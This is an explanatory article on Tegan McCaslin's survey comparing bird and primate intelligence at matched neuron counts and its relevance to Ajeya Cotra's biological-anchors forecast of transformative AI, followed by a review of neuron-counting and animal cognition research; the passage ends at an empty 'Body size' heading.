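# Tegan McCaslin's brain comparisons and the biological anchors forecasts of AI

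## McCaslin's studies and the biological anchors forecast

Some forecasters of artificial intelligence base their predictions on the human brain. They estimate how much computation a brain performs, assume that a machine of similar ability would need a comparable amount or some multiple of it, and work out when people will be able to afford that much computing power. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra released while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She started from six "biological anchors", quantities from biology that stand in for the computation needed to train an AI model. One of them is the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood.

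Such forecasts depend on the unsettled question of whether a brain's abilities owe more to its number of neurons, or nerve cells, or to its architecture, the way those neurons are arranged and connected. Species differ in both. If the number of neurons matters more, brain size is a fair guide to how much computation an AI needs, because any of several designs will work given enough hardware. If architecture matters more, a machine with a brain's computing power could still fall far short of a brain, and much of the work would be in finding the right design. Tegan McCaslin, then at the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, studied the biological side of this question shortly before Cotra began her report.

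### McCaslin's work on the brain

In the first piece, from March 2018, McCaslin estimated the total length of the brain's nerve fibres. McCaslin (2018) explained in a blog post of 30 March why a forecasting group would want this number. Computers have to move information as well as process it, and the length of the brain's wiring gives some idea of how hard that could be for engineers who already have enough raw computation. McCaslin wrote, however, that the lengths "can't really tell you anything on their own". The work took more than 40 hours instead of the planned Sunday afternoon, because neuroscientists had published so few of the necessary measurements. According to one author McCaslin consulted, even the textbook figure of 100 billion neurons in the human brain had no traceable source in the primary literature before the late 2000s.

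AI Impacts then published the comparison of birds and primates, *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), on 11 February 2019. McCaslin did the research, analysis and writing, and published a plain-language account, *Primates vs birds* (McCaslin, 2019), on 28 February. Survey participants who read descriptions of four species' behaviour rated the two larger-brained animals as more intelligent overall but favoured neither birds nor primates. McCaslin called this result inconclusive.

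McCaslin later worked on forecasting research and AI evaluation. At the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts for *Conditional Trees* to find forecasting questions whose answers would most change people's estimates of the risk from AI. Then, as an independent researcher, McCaslin was first author of *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for how developers report tests of their models' dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts before drawing up the standard.

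### Neocortex and pallium

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago. They still have much the same spinal cord, hindbrain and midbrain, which mostly handle movement, sensation and bodily rhythms. The large differences are in the upper forebrain, or pallium. In mammals this region is the cerebral cortex, most of which is neocortex, a six-layered tissue found only in mammals. Neurons in the neocortex form vertical columns, which connect to their neighbours and to distant parts of the brain. A bird's pallium has neither layers nor columns. Its neurons form clusters called nuclei, and McCaslin wrote that the tissue looks like "a structureless blob" under a microscope.

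For a long time, comparative anatomists thought the bird pallium was an enlarged version of the basal ganglia, a deeper structure that mammals also have, and concluded that birds had no cortex and a more primitive brain. They now think the pallium performs many of the functions of the mammalian cortex. It is less certain whether the two evolved separately. McCaslin's blog post describes the bird version as independently evolved, while the full AI Impacts article leaves the question open and notes that both tissues contain many pyramidal cells, a type of neuron that dates back to an early vertebrate. The more the two tissues inherited from a common ancestor, the less we can learn about unrelated designs by comparing them.

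Neuron counts also have to be compared carefully. Birds have small, tightly packed neurons, probably because extra weight makes flying harder, so a parrot can match a monkey's count with a much smaller brain. Most of a bird's neurons are in the forebrain, whereas mammals have a large share in the cerebellum, a dense structure at the back of the brain that researchers once linked only to movement. McCaslin matched species by neuron count for the whole brain, so the matched species could have very unequal counts for the cortex or pallium.

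### "More is Better" and "Structural Improvements"

McCaslin sorted the usual explanations for why some species are more intelligent than others into two classes. In "More is Better" models, the difference comes from having more brain tissue, neurons or synapses (the junctions between neurons), either in absolute terms or relative to body size. McCaslin considered the neuron count the simplest of these models that fits the evidence. In "Structural Improvements" models, the difference comes from better architecture, such as a larger forebrain relative to the rest of the brain, an arrangement in layers instead of nuclei, more folding of the cortex, or a change in how neurons develop and function.

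The classes overlap in places. McCaslin suggested that a large brain for a given body size, which looks like a matter of quantity, may be a sign that natural selection favoured intelligence in that species. If so, selection probably improved the brain's structure as well. Quantity and structure clearly both played a part in the evolution of intelligence. Nobody knows how much each contributed, partly because species that differ in both also differ in body plan, temperament and way of life, all of which affect how clever an animal appears to a human observer.

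Birds are a useful comparison because theirs is the only other living brain architecture that has reached the neuron counts of primate brains. AI Impacts reasoned that if primates were far more capable than birds with the same number of neurons, a lack of good design, more than of energy or hardware, probably held back the evolution of intelligence. Equal performance would mean that at least two architectures work. It might also hint that workable architectures are easy to find once an animal has enough neurons, but McCaslin labelled that reading speculative, and the blog post adds that two successes do not show that brains are easy to get right.

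McCaslin also hoped that the bird comparison could help to confirm or rule out a "hard step" on the way to primates, meaning an evolutionary transition so unlikely that it would never happen on most planets like Earth. The existence of humans is weak evidence about whether intelligence required such a step because, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2012, anyone able to ask the question must belong to a lineage that became intelligent, however unlikely that was. A separate lineage that also became intelligent would be much better evidence.

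### From the brain to training compute

Cotra says in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that she did most of the work on her report between about May 2019 and July 2020, so all of McCaslin's brain studies came first. She posted the report as a draft on 18 September 2020 and warned that the numbers were still in flux. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described this more concretely as a tenfold acceleration of growth, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

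Cotra told Filan about an older tradition of brain-based forecasting, which she associated with Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky. Forecasters in that tradition expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as a brain cost $1,000 or $10,000, and they arrived at dates between 2010 and 2030. She thought they left out a major expense, the search for the right program, without which a computer powerful enough to run a brain is of little use.

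Ajeya Cotra's method starts with an estimate of how much computation the brain does, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Joseph Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, put it between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s in a 2020 report. Scott Alexander explains the central figure of 10^15 in his Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors*: the brain has about 10^15 synapses, each passes on a signal roughly once a second, and each signal counts as about one operation.

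This figure counts synapses. There are about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so processing inside a neuron would dominate the total only if it took more than a thousand times as much computation as a signal at a synapse. Critics suspect that the brain does more computation than this figure captures. Carlsmith examined many places where the extra computation might occur and found most of them implausible. Cotra considered the figure the most important input to her model because it enters every anchor.

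She then raised it tenfold, to 10^16 FLOP/s. She told Filan that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than natural ones. A camera, for example, captures less detail than an eye and costs more to make. Solar panels are a partial exception, since they convert light more efficiently than leaves but are far more expensive to produce. She reduced this adjustment by one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does. This step accounts for brain architecture only through a rough analogy with other technologies.

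Cotra next estimated the computation needed to train a model, which is far more than the computation needed to run it. For three of her anchors, she imagined a neural network that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s and has about 10^15 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Extrapolating from existing models, she estimated that training it would take roughly 10^30 FLOP multiplied by the "horizon length" in seconds, which is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, a model that plays StarCraft may wait ten minutes for the end of the game, and an animal may wait years to reproduce. Cotra did not know which case transformative AI would resemble, so she used short, medium and long ranges of horizon length.

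The table gives all six anchors, with central estimates from a 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% or 20% |
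| Genome | Brain-like computation, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

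The summaries differ on two of the weights. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, while Astral Codex Ten reverses them. Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low. She admitted that the weights were the most subjective part, but equal weights gave a similar chance of transformative AI within 30 years. The choice of weights made more difference to the chance within five or ten years.

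The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to 10^24 FLOP, only a little more than OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. By 2022 Google had trained PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and neither model transformed the economy. Cotra already thought in 2020 that the raw figure was much too low, because machine learning systems needed longer than people to learn the same task. She adjusted for this and for the inefficiency of human designs, which raised the figure to the 10^28 in the table.

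For the evolution anchor, Cotra had to guess how much computation all animals with neurons have ever performed. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes the key passage. Most of our ancestors were tiny, so she gave the average one the computing power of a nematode worm, about 10^4 FLOP/s, and assumed that 10^21 individuals were alive at any time. Over roughly a billion years, or 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^16 × 10^4 × 10^21 = 10^41 FLOP. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky considered the anchor very conservative, since machine learning can progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection.

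The raw figures for the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^17 because the anchors make different assumptions about what researchers can design. The lifetime anchor assumes they can write a learning procedure about as good as the one a baby is born with, while the evolution anchor assumes they must repeat the whole search that produced it. McCaslin's question about how easily evolution finds a working brain is therefore most directly relevant to choosing between these two anchors.

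### From training compute to a date

Cotra last asked when a developer could afford the training run. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a run requiring 10^33 FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and algorithmic progress to reduce the amount of computation needed for the same performance. In image recognition that amount had fallen 44-fold in seven years, but she assumed it would halve only every two to three years, because she thought progress was easier in a well-understood field. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

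If the price of computation and the amount required both halve every two and a half years, the ten-quadrillion-dollar run would cost about $150 billion by 2040. On Cotra's path, spending would be around $180 billion by then, enough to pay for it. The higher anchors take longer to become affordable, and the evolution anchor takes the longest.

Across all the anchors and weights, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision, and in 2022 moved it to 2040. The original median was not very sensitive to the model's inputs. When Astral Codex Ten changed the weights, cut the maximum spending to a tenth and altered the growth and price trends, it moved only to about 2065. While all three trends continue, a tenfold error in the FLOP needed for training shifts the date at which the run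 becomes affordable by only two or three years, and by about four once spending reaches its ceiling. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s shifts the date more under the three horizon anchors, because a larger network also has more parameters and needs more data to set them, so the training requirement changes by more than a factor of ten.

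## The survey comparing birds and primates

McCaslin could not compare birds and primates by their results on the same tests, because psychologists had given very few comparable tasks to even two species of bird, and fewer still to both birds and primates. The alternative was to judge the animals by what researchers had seen them do in the wild.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, had tried this with primates. They searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and the extraction of hidden food, added published figures on tactical deception, and compared 62 species. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many reports of the others, and a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation. Species that scored high on this factor also did better in laboratory tests, which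 is the result McCaslin relied on. AI Impacts puts that correlation at 0.7, a figure that probably comes from a combined analysis in which the laboratory scores had a loading of 0.73 on the common factor. The direct correlation was about 0.6 in a sample of 18, and about 0.5 after a correction for how closely the animals are related. Field reports are a useful but loose guide to how primates perform in the laboratory. Reader and colleagues also warned that comparisons between distant groups with very different brain architectures, such as McCaslin's comparison of birds and primates, "will be problematic".

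### Choosing the animals

McCaslin wanted a larger-brained and a smaller-brained animal from each group, matched across the groups by the number of neurons in the whole brain. Four animals allow a better test than two because, if the smaller-brained animal from one group outperformed both animals from the other, brain structure would be the likely reason.

According to AI Impacts, only five primates had a published neuron count in the range that birds reach, and field researchers had reported little about the behaviour of three of them (a galago, a marmoset and a mouse lemur). That left the squirrel monkey, with 3.2 billion neurons, and the owl monkey, with 1.5 billion. The only bird close to the squirrel monkey was the blue-and-yellow macaw, with 3.1 billion, a parrot whose neurons Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) counted for *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*.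 Two birds matched the owl monkey: the grey parrot, with 1.6 billion, and the rook, a member of the crow family, with 1.5 billion. McCaslin chose the grey parrot because its lineage split from the macaw's about 30 million years ago, roughly when the two monkeys' lineages split. The lineages of the macaw and the rook split about 80 million years ago.

McCaslin expected a twofold difference in neurons to be large enough to show up in noisy data but not so large that the answer would be trivial. Humans have three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. In an earlier AI Impacts analysis of primates' laboratory tests, a twofold difference in neurons was about the smallest that reliably went with a difference in scores.

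The real gap between squirrel monkeys and owl monkeys may be smaller. The counts come from two monkeys of each species, two grey parrots and one macaw. The two squirrel monkeys had unusually large brains, averaging 30.2 grams, compared with 24.0 grams for 216 others, while the two owl monkeys were slightly below average for their species. If neurons increase in proportion to brain mass, as they roughly do in primates, a typical squirrel monkey has about 2.5 billion and a typical owl monkey about 1.6 billion, a ratio of about 1.5. McCaslin also pooled field reports from every species in a genus, which is common in the study of animal behaviour, and found little or no overlap in brain size between the larger-brained and smaller-brained genera. But the brain of Azara's owl monkey averages 21.1 grams, almost the same as the Central American squirrel monkey's 21.4 grams.

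### From field reports to ratings

For each genus, McCaslin searched English-language journals for behaviour that suggested learning, flexibility, problem-solving or complex communication. The search left out anything that involved training or contact with people, including the well-known experiments with Alex, a grey parrot that learned to name objects in English. McCaslin sorted the reports into eight categories: tool use, navigation and range, choice of shelter, group dynamics, mating, care of young, play, and defence against predators. McCaslin then briefly summarised how each genus typically behaved in each category, with any details that might show how much of the behaviour was learned.

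Participants read these summaries without the animals' names or brain sizes and, as far as possible, without clues to whether an animal was a bird or a primate. They rated the "cognitive complexity" of the behaviour. McCaslin preferred this phrase to "intelligence" because people confuse intelligence with rationality or being well adapted. Participants compared each animal only with the others in the same category. Afterwards they rated, from one to five, how much evidence of intelligence each category contained, and McCaslin used these ratings to weight the scores.

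One reader of *Neurons And Intelligence*, Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post about the study, objected in the comments that animal minds are too specialised for a single scale, since some birds that seem dull in most respects have an excellent memory for where they hid food. A commenter writing as the study's author replied that this was why the survey covered every domain of behaviour and compared animals only within a domain. The commenter did not think the four animals had turned out to have radically different specialisations.

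The participants were not experts on animals, but McCaslin defended the use of their opinions by citing evidence on how well people judge one another's intelligence. In a 1977 study by Bailey and Mettetal, people's ratings of their spouses' intelligence correlated at 0.6 with the spouses' test scores. *Convergence of stranger ratings of personality and intelligence* (Borkenau and Liebler, 1993) compared ratings by acquaintances and by strangers with test results. AI Impacts gives the correlations as 0.3 for acquaintances and 0.38 for strangers who had only watched a short video of the person reading from a script. These correlations are modest, since 0.6 accounts for about a third of the variation in test scores and 0.3 for less than a tenth.

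An unfamiliar animal could be harder to rate than a person, because people pick up on education, status and other signs of what earlier judges thought, and they know how humans normally behave. It could also be easier, because the studies of human ratings used college samples, whose members differ less in intelligence than two species might, and the raters saw only a small part of each person's behaviour. McCaslin expected the animal ratings to be less accurate than ratings of people, "but not radically so". No test has confirmed this. Accuracy may also depend on who does the rating. PsyPost's *intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* describes an experiment in which participants watched 50 one-minute videos of people whose intelligence had already been measured. The more intelligent participants judged it more accurately.

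### Who took part

McCaslin first gave a long version of the questionnaire, with all eight categories and a ten-point scale, to 12 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A panel of six also completed it: McCaslin, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, Carl Shulman, Finan Adamson, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts. McCaslin had written the descriptions and so knew which animal was which.

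The final version went to 104 Mechanical Turk workers, who had to wait before moving to the next page and were asked to explain the instructions in their own words. McCaslin excluded those who had understood the task poorly, which left 77. The article's summary lists 83 participants, presumably these 77 plus the panel of six, though AI Impacts does not explain the figure.

McCaslin reduced the eight categories to four between the two versions. Navigation and shelter became one category, and group dynamics, mating and some details about play were combined into "social dynamics". McCaslin dropped defence against predators because the pilot workers had found it uninformative. They had also found play uninformative, although the panel rated it among the most important categories. The changes shortened the survey but gave tool use more influence, since it was now one category in four instead of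 one in eight.

### Results by category

The table shows the differences between average ratings in the final survey. A plus sign means the first animal named scored higher, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.01. The first two columns compare a larger brain with a smaller one from the same group, and the last two compare a primate with a bird that has about as many neurons in its whole brain.

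| Category | Squirrel monkey vs owl monkey | Macaw vs grey parrot | Squirrel monkey vs macaw | Owl monkey vs grey parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +3.7* | +3.6* | +0.1 | No tool use in either |
| Navigation and shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0* | +1.0* |
| Social dynamics | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9* |
| Care of young | Not measured | −0.4 | +0.1 | Not measured |

Participants rated tool use as the best evidence of intelligence, 0.6 to 1.0 points above the other categories. It also produced by far the largest differences between animals. Both larger-brained animals used tools in the wild. McCaslin found no reports of either smaller-brained animal doing so, so those two share a single score.

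No other category shows a significant effect of brain size within either group. The larger monkey and the larger parrot both did slightly worse than their smaller relatives on navigation and slightly better on social behaviour. If tool use is excluded and the remaining categories count equally, the squirrel monkey's average lead over the owl monkey falls to 0.05 points, and the macaw ends up 0.13 points behind the grey parrot. The larger-brained animals' overall advantage in the final survey therefore comes entirely from tool use.

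The tie between birds and primates also reflects opposing differences that nearly cancel out. In both matched pairs, the primate scored a full point higher on navigation and shelter, while the bird scored 0.8 or 0.9 points higher on social behaviour (the 0.8 difference narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.06). Outside tool use, participants therefore distinguished birds from primates more reliably than large brains from small ones.

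This fits poorly with McCaslin's remark that neither group seemed clearly better at any particular kind of behaviour. But McCaslin also gave a reason to distrust the differences, which is that primatologists and ornithologists write about different things. Primatologists describe animal calls and their functions in detail, while the bird literature McCaslin found treated them more casually. There was also little information about how far either parrot ranges, and navigating in the air may take different skills from navigating on the ground. Some of the apparent differences between birds and primates may therefore come from how researchers studied and described them. Reporting habits could also hide real differences, so the tie is not much safer as evidence.

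The panel of six found a broader effect of brain size. Across most of the eight categories, its members agreed fairly well that the squirrel monkey and the macaw outranked the grey parrot, and they agreed strongly that all three outranked the owl monkey. The squirrel monkey ranked slightly ahead of the macaw, so the primates came both first and last. The panel had read longer descriptions than the final participants, which may have helped, but the group was very small and included the study's designer.

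### How much the survey can support

Participants rated only four genera. The p-values measure how consistently people responded to the same descriptions, and recruiting thousands more people would not have increased the number of genera. If brain size had nothing to do with intelligence and the four animals were ranked at random, the two with larger brains would still take the top two places one time in six. McCaslin acknowledged that so few genera could not support strong conclusions about neuron count or architecture, but explained in the blog post that a small sample made it possible to study each animal closely.

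In scoring tool use, McCaslin followed the usual convention of assuming that an animal does not use tools until someone has seen it do so, and told readers who disagreed to treat the smaller-brained animals' scores as a lower bound. Janzen, Janzen and Pond had described a captive grey parrot using tools in 1976, which gave reason to doubt that the species lacked the ability. McCaslin suggested that grey parrots and owl monkeys might rarely use tools in the wild because they are warier of unfamiliar objects than macaws and squirrel monkeys are. Reader and colleagues noted that rooks, too, use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild, and took this as a sign that tool use can come from general cognitive ability.

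Later work on parrots further weakens the case for treating a lack of reported tool use as a sign of lower intelligence. Bastos, Claessens and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of self-care tooling and phylogenetic modeling reveal parrot tool use*, searched YouTube and found tool use in 17 parrot species that the scientific literature had missed, raising the known total from 11 to 28. One was the Timneh parrot, which belongs to the same genus as the grey parrot. Every case involved a pet scratching itself, often with a moulted feather. There is still no evidence that wild parrots do this, so the finding does not contradict McCaslin's statement about wild behaviour. Bastos and colleagues also found that parrots with larger brains for their body size were more likely to be tool users. That agrees with the direction of McCaslin's result, although relative brain size is a different measure from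 neuron count.

Even if the absence of tool use is real, the comparison may have exaggerated its importance. McCaslin pointed out that participants were rating a striking behaviour against nothing, when the smaller-brained animals probably have some less obvious form of problem-solving that observers did not think worth recording. Still, participants had some reason to give tool use so much importance, since it was the behaviour most closely tied to the general factor in the primate data of Reader and colleagues, with a loading of 0.88. The social category has less support. McCaslin included group behaviour partly because researchers believe that group size is associated with intelligence, but Reader and colleagues found no significant relationship between group size and either their general factor or laboratory performance.

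Another difficulty is that the four species had not been studied equally. Squirrel monkeys had the best coverage, and much of the grey parrot material came from two sources by one author. Reader and colleagues had adjusted their scores for the number of papers published on each species. McCaslin marked where coverage was thin but did not correct for it, and according to the blog post, coverage "fell well short of adequate in some categories". Uneven coverage could partly explain the gap between the two monkeys. It explains the gap between the parrots less convincingly, because researchers had studied wild macaws no more than wild grey parrots but had still seen the macaws use tools. McCaslin also thought that scientists tend to look for the most complex behaviour an animal shows, so the important evidence was less likely to be missing.

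Nobody has checked the method against animals whose relative intelligence is better known. McCaslin proposed doing so with humans and chimpanzees, or with primates that already have laboratory scores. In the blog post, McCaslin was pleasantly surprised that the ratings were not all noise and matched the author's own intuitions. The raters' agreement is encouraging, but they could agree just because most people think of tool use as clever.

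A perfect tie would also be limited evidence about brain architecture. The older brain structures that birds and primates share might perform functions that both kinds of pallium depend on. McCaslin thought this less likely because octopuses are capable animals without any of the vertebrate structures. Also, no bird brain has a neuron count comparable to a great ape's. Flight may have kept bird brains small, or their architecture may stop working well at larger sizes.

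Alexander drew a firmer conclusion from the survey. On Slate Star Codex, he emphasised that participants had rated birds with more neurons as smarter than primates with fewer, which he took to suggest that the different organisation of their brains "doesn't matter much". The macaw outscored the owl monkey on tool use and social behaviour but scored 1.5 points lower on navigation and shelter. McCaslin wrote in the blog post that the study mostly showed that the old belief in primate exceptionalism "doesn't really hold water", and that evolution seemed to have gained a lot by adding neurons. McCaslin also warned that even a definitive ranking of these four animals would not prove that birds and primates have equal ability per neuron.

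The AI Impacts article is more cautious in its formal conclusion. It says that the data "do not support the hypothesis that one tissue architecture is greatly superior" as a rule, and that the evidence "weakly supports" the alternative that a bird and a primate are about equally intelligent if their whole brains contain about the same number of neurons.

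## Neuron number and brain structure in anatomy and cognitive tests

McCaslin could match birds and primates by neuron count because neuroscientists had found a quick way to count neurons, called the isotropic fractionator. They grind brain tissue in detergent until it becomes a uniform suspension of cell nuclei. They count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, then use a stain to find what share came from neurons.

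Olkowicz and colleagues used this method in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* and found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) reports that the pallium holds 62% of all neurons in parrots and 78% in songbirds, while the primate cortex holds about 19%. A rook's brain weighs the same as a marmoset's but has three times as many pallial neurons.

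By these percentages, a parrot has on average about three times as many pallial neurons as a primate with the same total, so McCaslin's whole-brain matches could be quite unequal. Individual species differ from the average, so the gap between the animals she matched may have been smaller. But if the pallium produces most of what people recognise as intelligence, the parrots had an advantage, and a tie would suggest that the monkeys achieved more per pallial neuron.

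Primates have an advantage over other mammals because their cortex gains less weight as its number of neurons, N, rises. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped to develop the counting method, and her co-workers have measured this relationship. According to Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, the weight of the cortex rises as N^1.09 in primates and as N^1.58 in other mammals. A cortex with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 12 times as heavy in primates and about 38 times as heavy in other mammals. In most mammals the neurons become larger and sparser as the cortex grows, but primates largely avoid this. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate cortex of its weight.

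Cortical counts put animals in a plausible order. Humans have twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas and orangutans, and chimpanzees have 7.4 billion. Among 111 bird species, Güntürkün and colleagues report, the number of pallial neurons was the best predictor of complex cognition. The idea has also spread beyond neuroscience, for example in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*

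### Elephants and whales

An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a person. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion in one adult male. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, where they may process signals from the trunk or from very low-pitched calls. The cortex weighed twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number.

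This is strong evidence against using whole-brain counts to compare distantly related animals, as McCaslin did, but weaker evidence for using cortical counts instead. Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined was the best guide to cognitive ability. On that measure elephants should be far more intelligent than people, and after the elephant count her group favoured the cortex alone. The change is reasonable if the extra cerebellar neurons serve the trunk, but the same elephant data cannot then be an independent test of the revised idea.

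Pilot whales would be a more serious exception, because their reported surplus of neurons is in the neocortex. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, examined thin sections from the brains of ten long-finned pilot whales and estimated an average of 37.2 billion neocortical neurons, almost twice the human estimate from the same method. They concluded that the number of neocortical neurons does not explain why humans are cognitively superior to whales. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, also reported that killer whales have more cortical neurons than humans.

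These estimates are now in doubt. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved half the brain of a minke whale and calculated that the whole cortex had 3.2 billion neurons. An earlier team, working from thin sections, had estimated 12.8 billion. That team sampled only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, so a small sampling error could have greatly changed the total. Mortensen and colleagues based their pilot whale estimate on an average of 198 counted neurons per animal. Herculano-Houzel's group predicts about 3 billion for the pilot whale, less than a tenth of that estimate, based on the pattern in hoofed mammals, the whales' closest relatives on land.

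The recount covered only one minke whale, a baleen whale distantly related to pilot whales. Herculano-Houzel, whose hypothesis the pilot whale figure would have refuted, also co-wrote the recount. But the two methods gave fairly similar numbers for the minke whale's other brain cells, which are far more common than neurons and so easier to sample. This makes undersampling of neurons a convincing explanation, and the pilot whale is a poor counterexample until someone recounts its brain.

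### Packing density and signal speed

Bird cognition is harder to explain by cortical neuron count. A raven has 1.2 billion pallial neurons and a kea, a New Zealand parrot, has 1.28 billion, each about a sixth as many as a chimpanzee. If these birds are as capable as apes, as Güntürkün and colleagues argue, something else must compensate for their smaller number of neurons.

Differences in intelligence among mammals may partly reflect how fast their brains process information. Dicke and Roth (2015), in *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence*, argued that four properties together fit these differences best: the number of cortical neurons, how densely they are packed, the distance between them, and how fast signals travel along their fibres. Dense packing gives signals less far to go, and thicker insulation makes them travel faster, so a brain can complete more steps in the same time.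 A large whale brain does badly by this standard because its neurons are sparse. The commentary *Bird brains* extends the idea to parrots and songbirds, whose small, densely packed neurons may communicate faster than those of mammals.

This account does not fit neatly into either of McCaslin's classes, since it keeps the number of neurons and adds features of their arrangement. Its flexibility is a weakness, because four properties can be made to fit a set of species more easily than one. Evidence from humans partly supports it. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* reports that people with higher IQ scores had neurons with faster electrical impulses and larger, more complex dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Larger branches take up more room, so the greater speed here did not come from tighter packing. Differences between people may, however, have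 other causes than differences between species.

### Laboratory tests

Psychologists can avoid some of the survey's problems by giving different species the same tasks. The most comprehensive set is the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Herrmann and colleagues introduced in 2007. Ten of its 16 tasks concern the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as cups move, judging quantities and using tools. The other six are social, such as learning from a demonstration or understanding what a person is reaching for. Herrmann's group tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and better on the social ones.

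Smaller-brained primates have done surprisingly well. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) then tested three lemur species in *The lemur baseline*, using 13 ruffed lemurs, up to 27 ring-tailed lemurs and up to 16 mouse lemurs. Mouse lemurs have a brain volume of 1.6 cubic centimetres, compared with 368 for chimpanzees.

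The lemurs matched the monkeys and apes on the social tasks overall. On the physical tasks, chimpanzees did better than all three lemur species, and orangutans did better than two of them. Most of this advantage came from spatial tasks and from using a stick to rake in food, which only chimpanzees, orangutans and one ring-tailed lemur managed. When the researchers left out the raking task, chimpanzees and mouse lemurs were the only pair of ape and lemur species that differed significantly in causal understanding. Among the lemurs, brain size made no clear difference. Mouse lemurs found a hidden reward in 67% of the spatial memory trials, and ruffed lemurs, whose brains are 20 times larger, found it in 54%.

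Fichtel and colleagues wrote that they were not suggesting lemurs are as capable as larger-brained primates, a more careful position than the headline of the Primate Center's press release, *Primate brain size does not predict their intelligence* (2020). They also pointed out several problems with the tests. An animal that chooses at random among two or three cups still gets the food half or a third of the time, so it has little reason to think hard. Some fish and insects have the basic number skills that the battery measures. Raking in food requires a precise grip, which lemurs lack. No lemur solved the social learning task, but the demonstrator was a human, and other lemurs might have been better teachers.

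Results from birds raise further doubts about the battery. Krasheninnikova, Berardi and colleagues (2019), in *Primate cognition test battery in parrots*, found that four parrot species performed no better than chance throughout the battery, yet scored significantly worse than the primates on only one scale. If guessing is so hard to distinguish from a primate's performance, similar scores are poor evidence of similar ability, including for the lemurs. Pika and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, found that ravens did much better, matching chimpanzees and orangutans on everything except spatial skills.

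Parrots and crows also differ on a simpler test of self-control. An animal first learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to an end instead of bumping into the side. MacLean and colleagues gave this test to 36 species, mostly mammals, and those with the largest brains did best. When other researchers added more birds, success roughly followed the number of pallial neurons rather than brain size.

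In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) therefore expected parrots to do as well as crows and ravens, which succeed in 96% of trials. Their 38 parrots succeeded in 45%, and the grey parrots, the species whose neuron count McCaslin used, in only 34%. Some parrots seemed to touch the tube out of curiosity, but ignoring touches away from the food raised the overall score to 57% and hardly changed the grey parrots' score. Either the number of pallial neurons is a poor guide to self-control, or the test measures something else in parrots.

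### Body size

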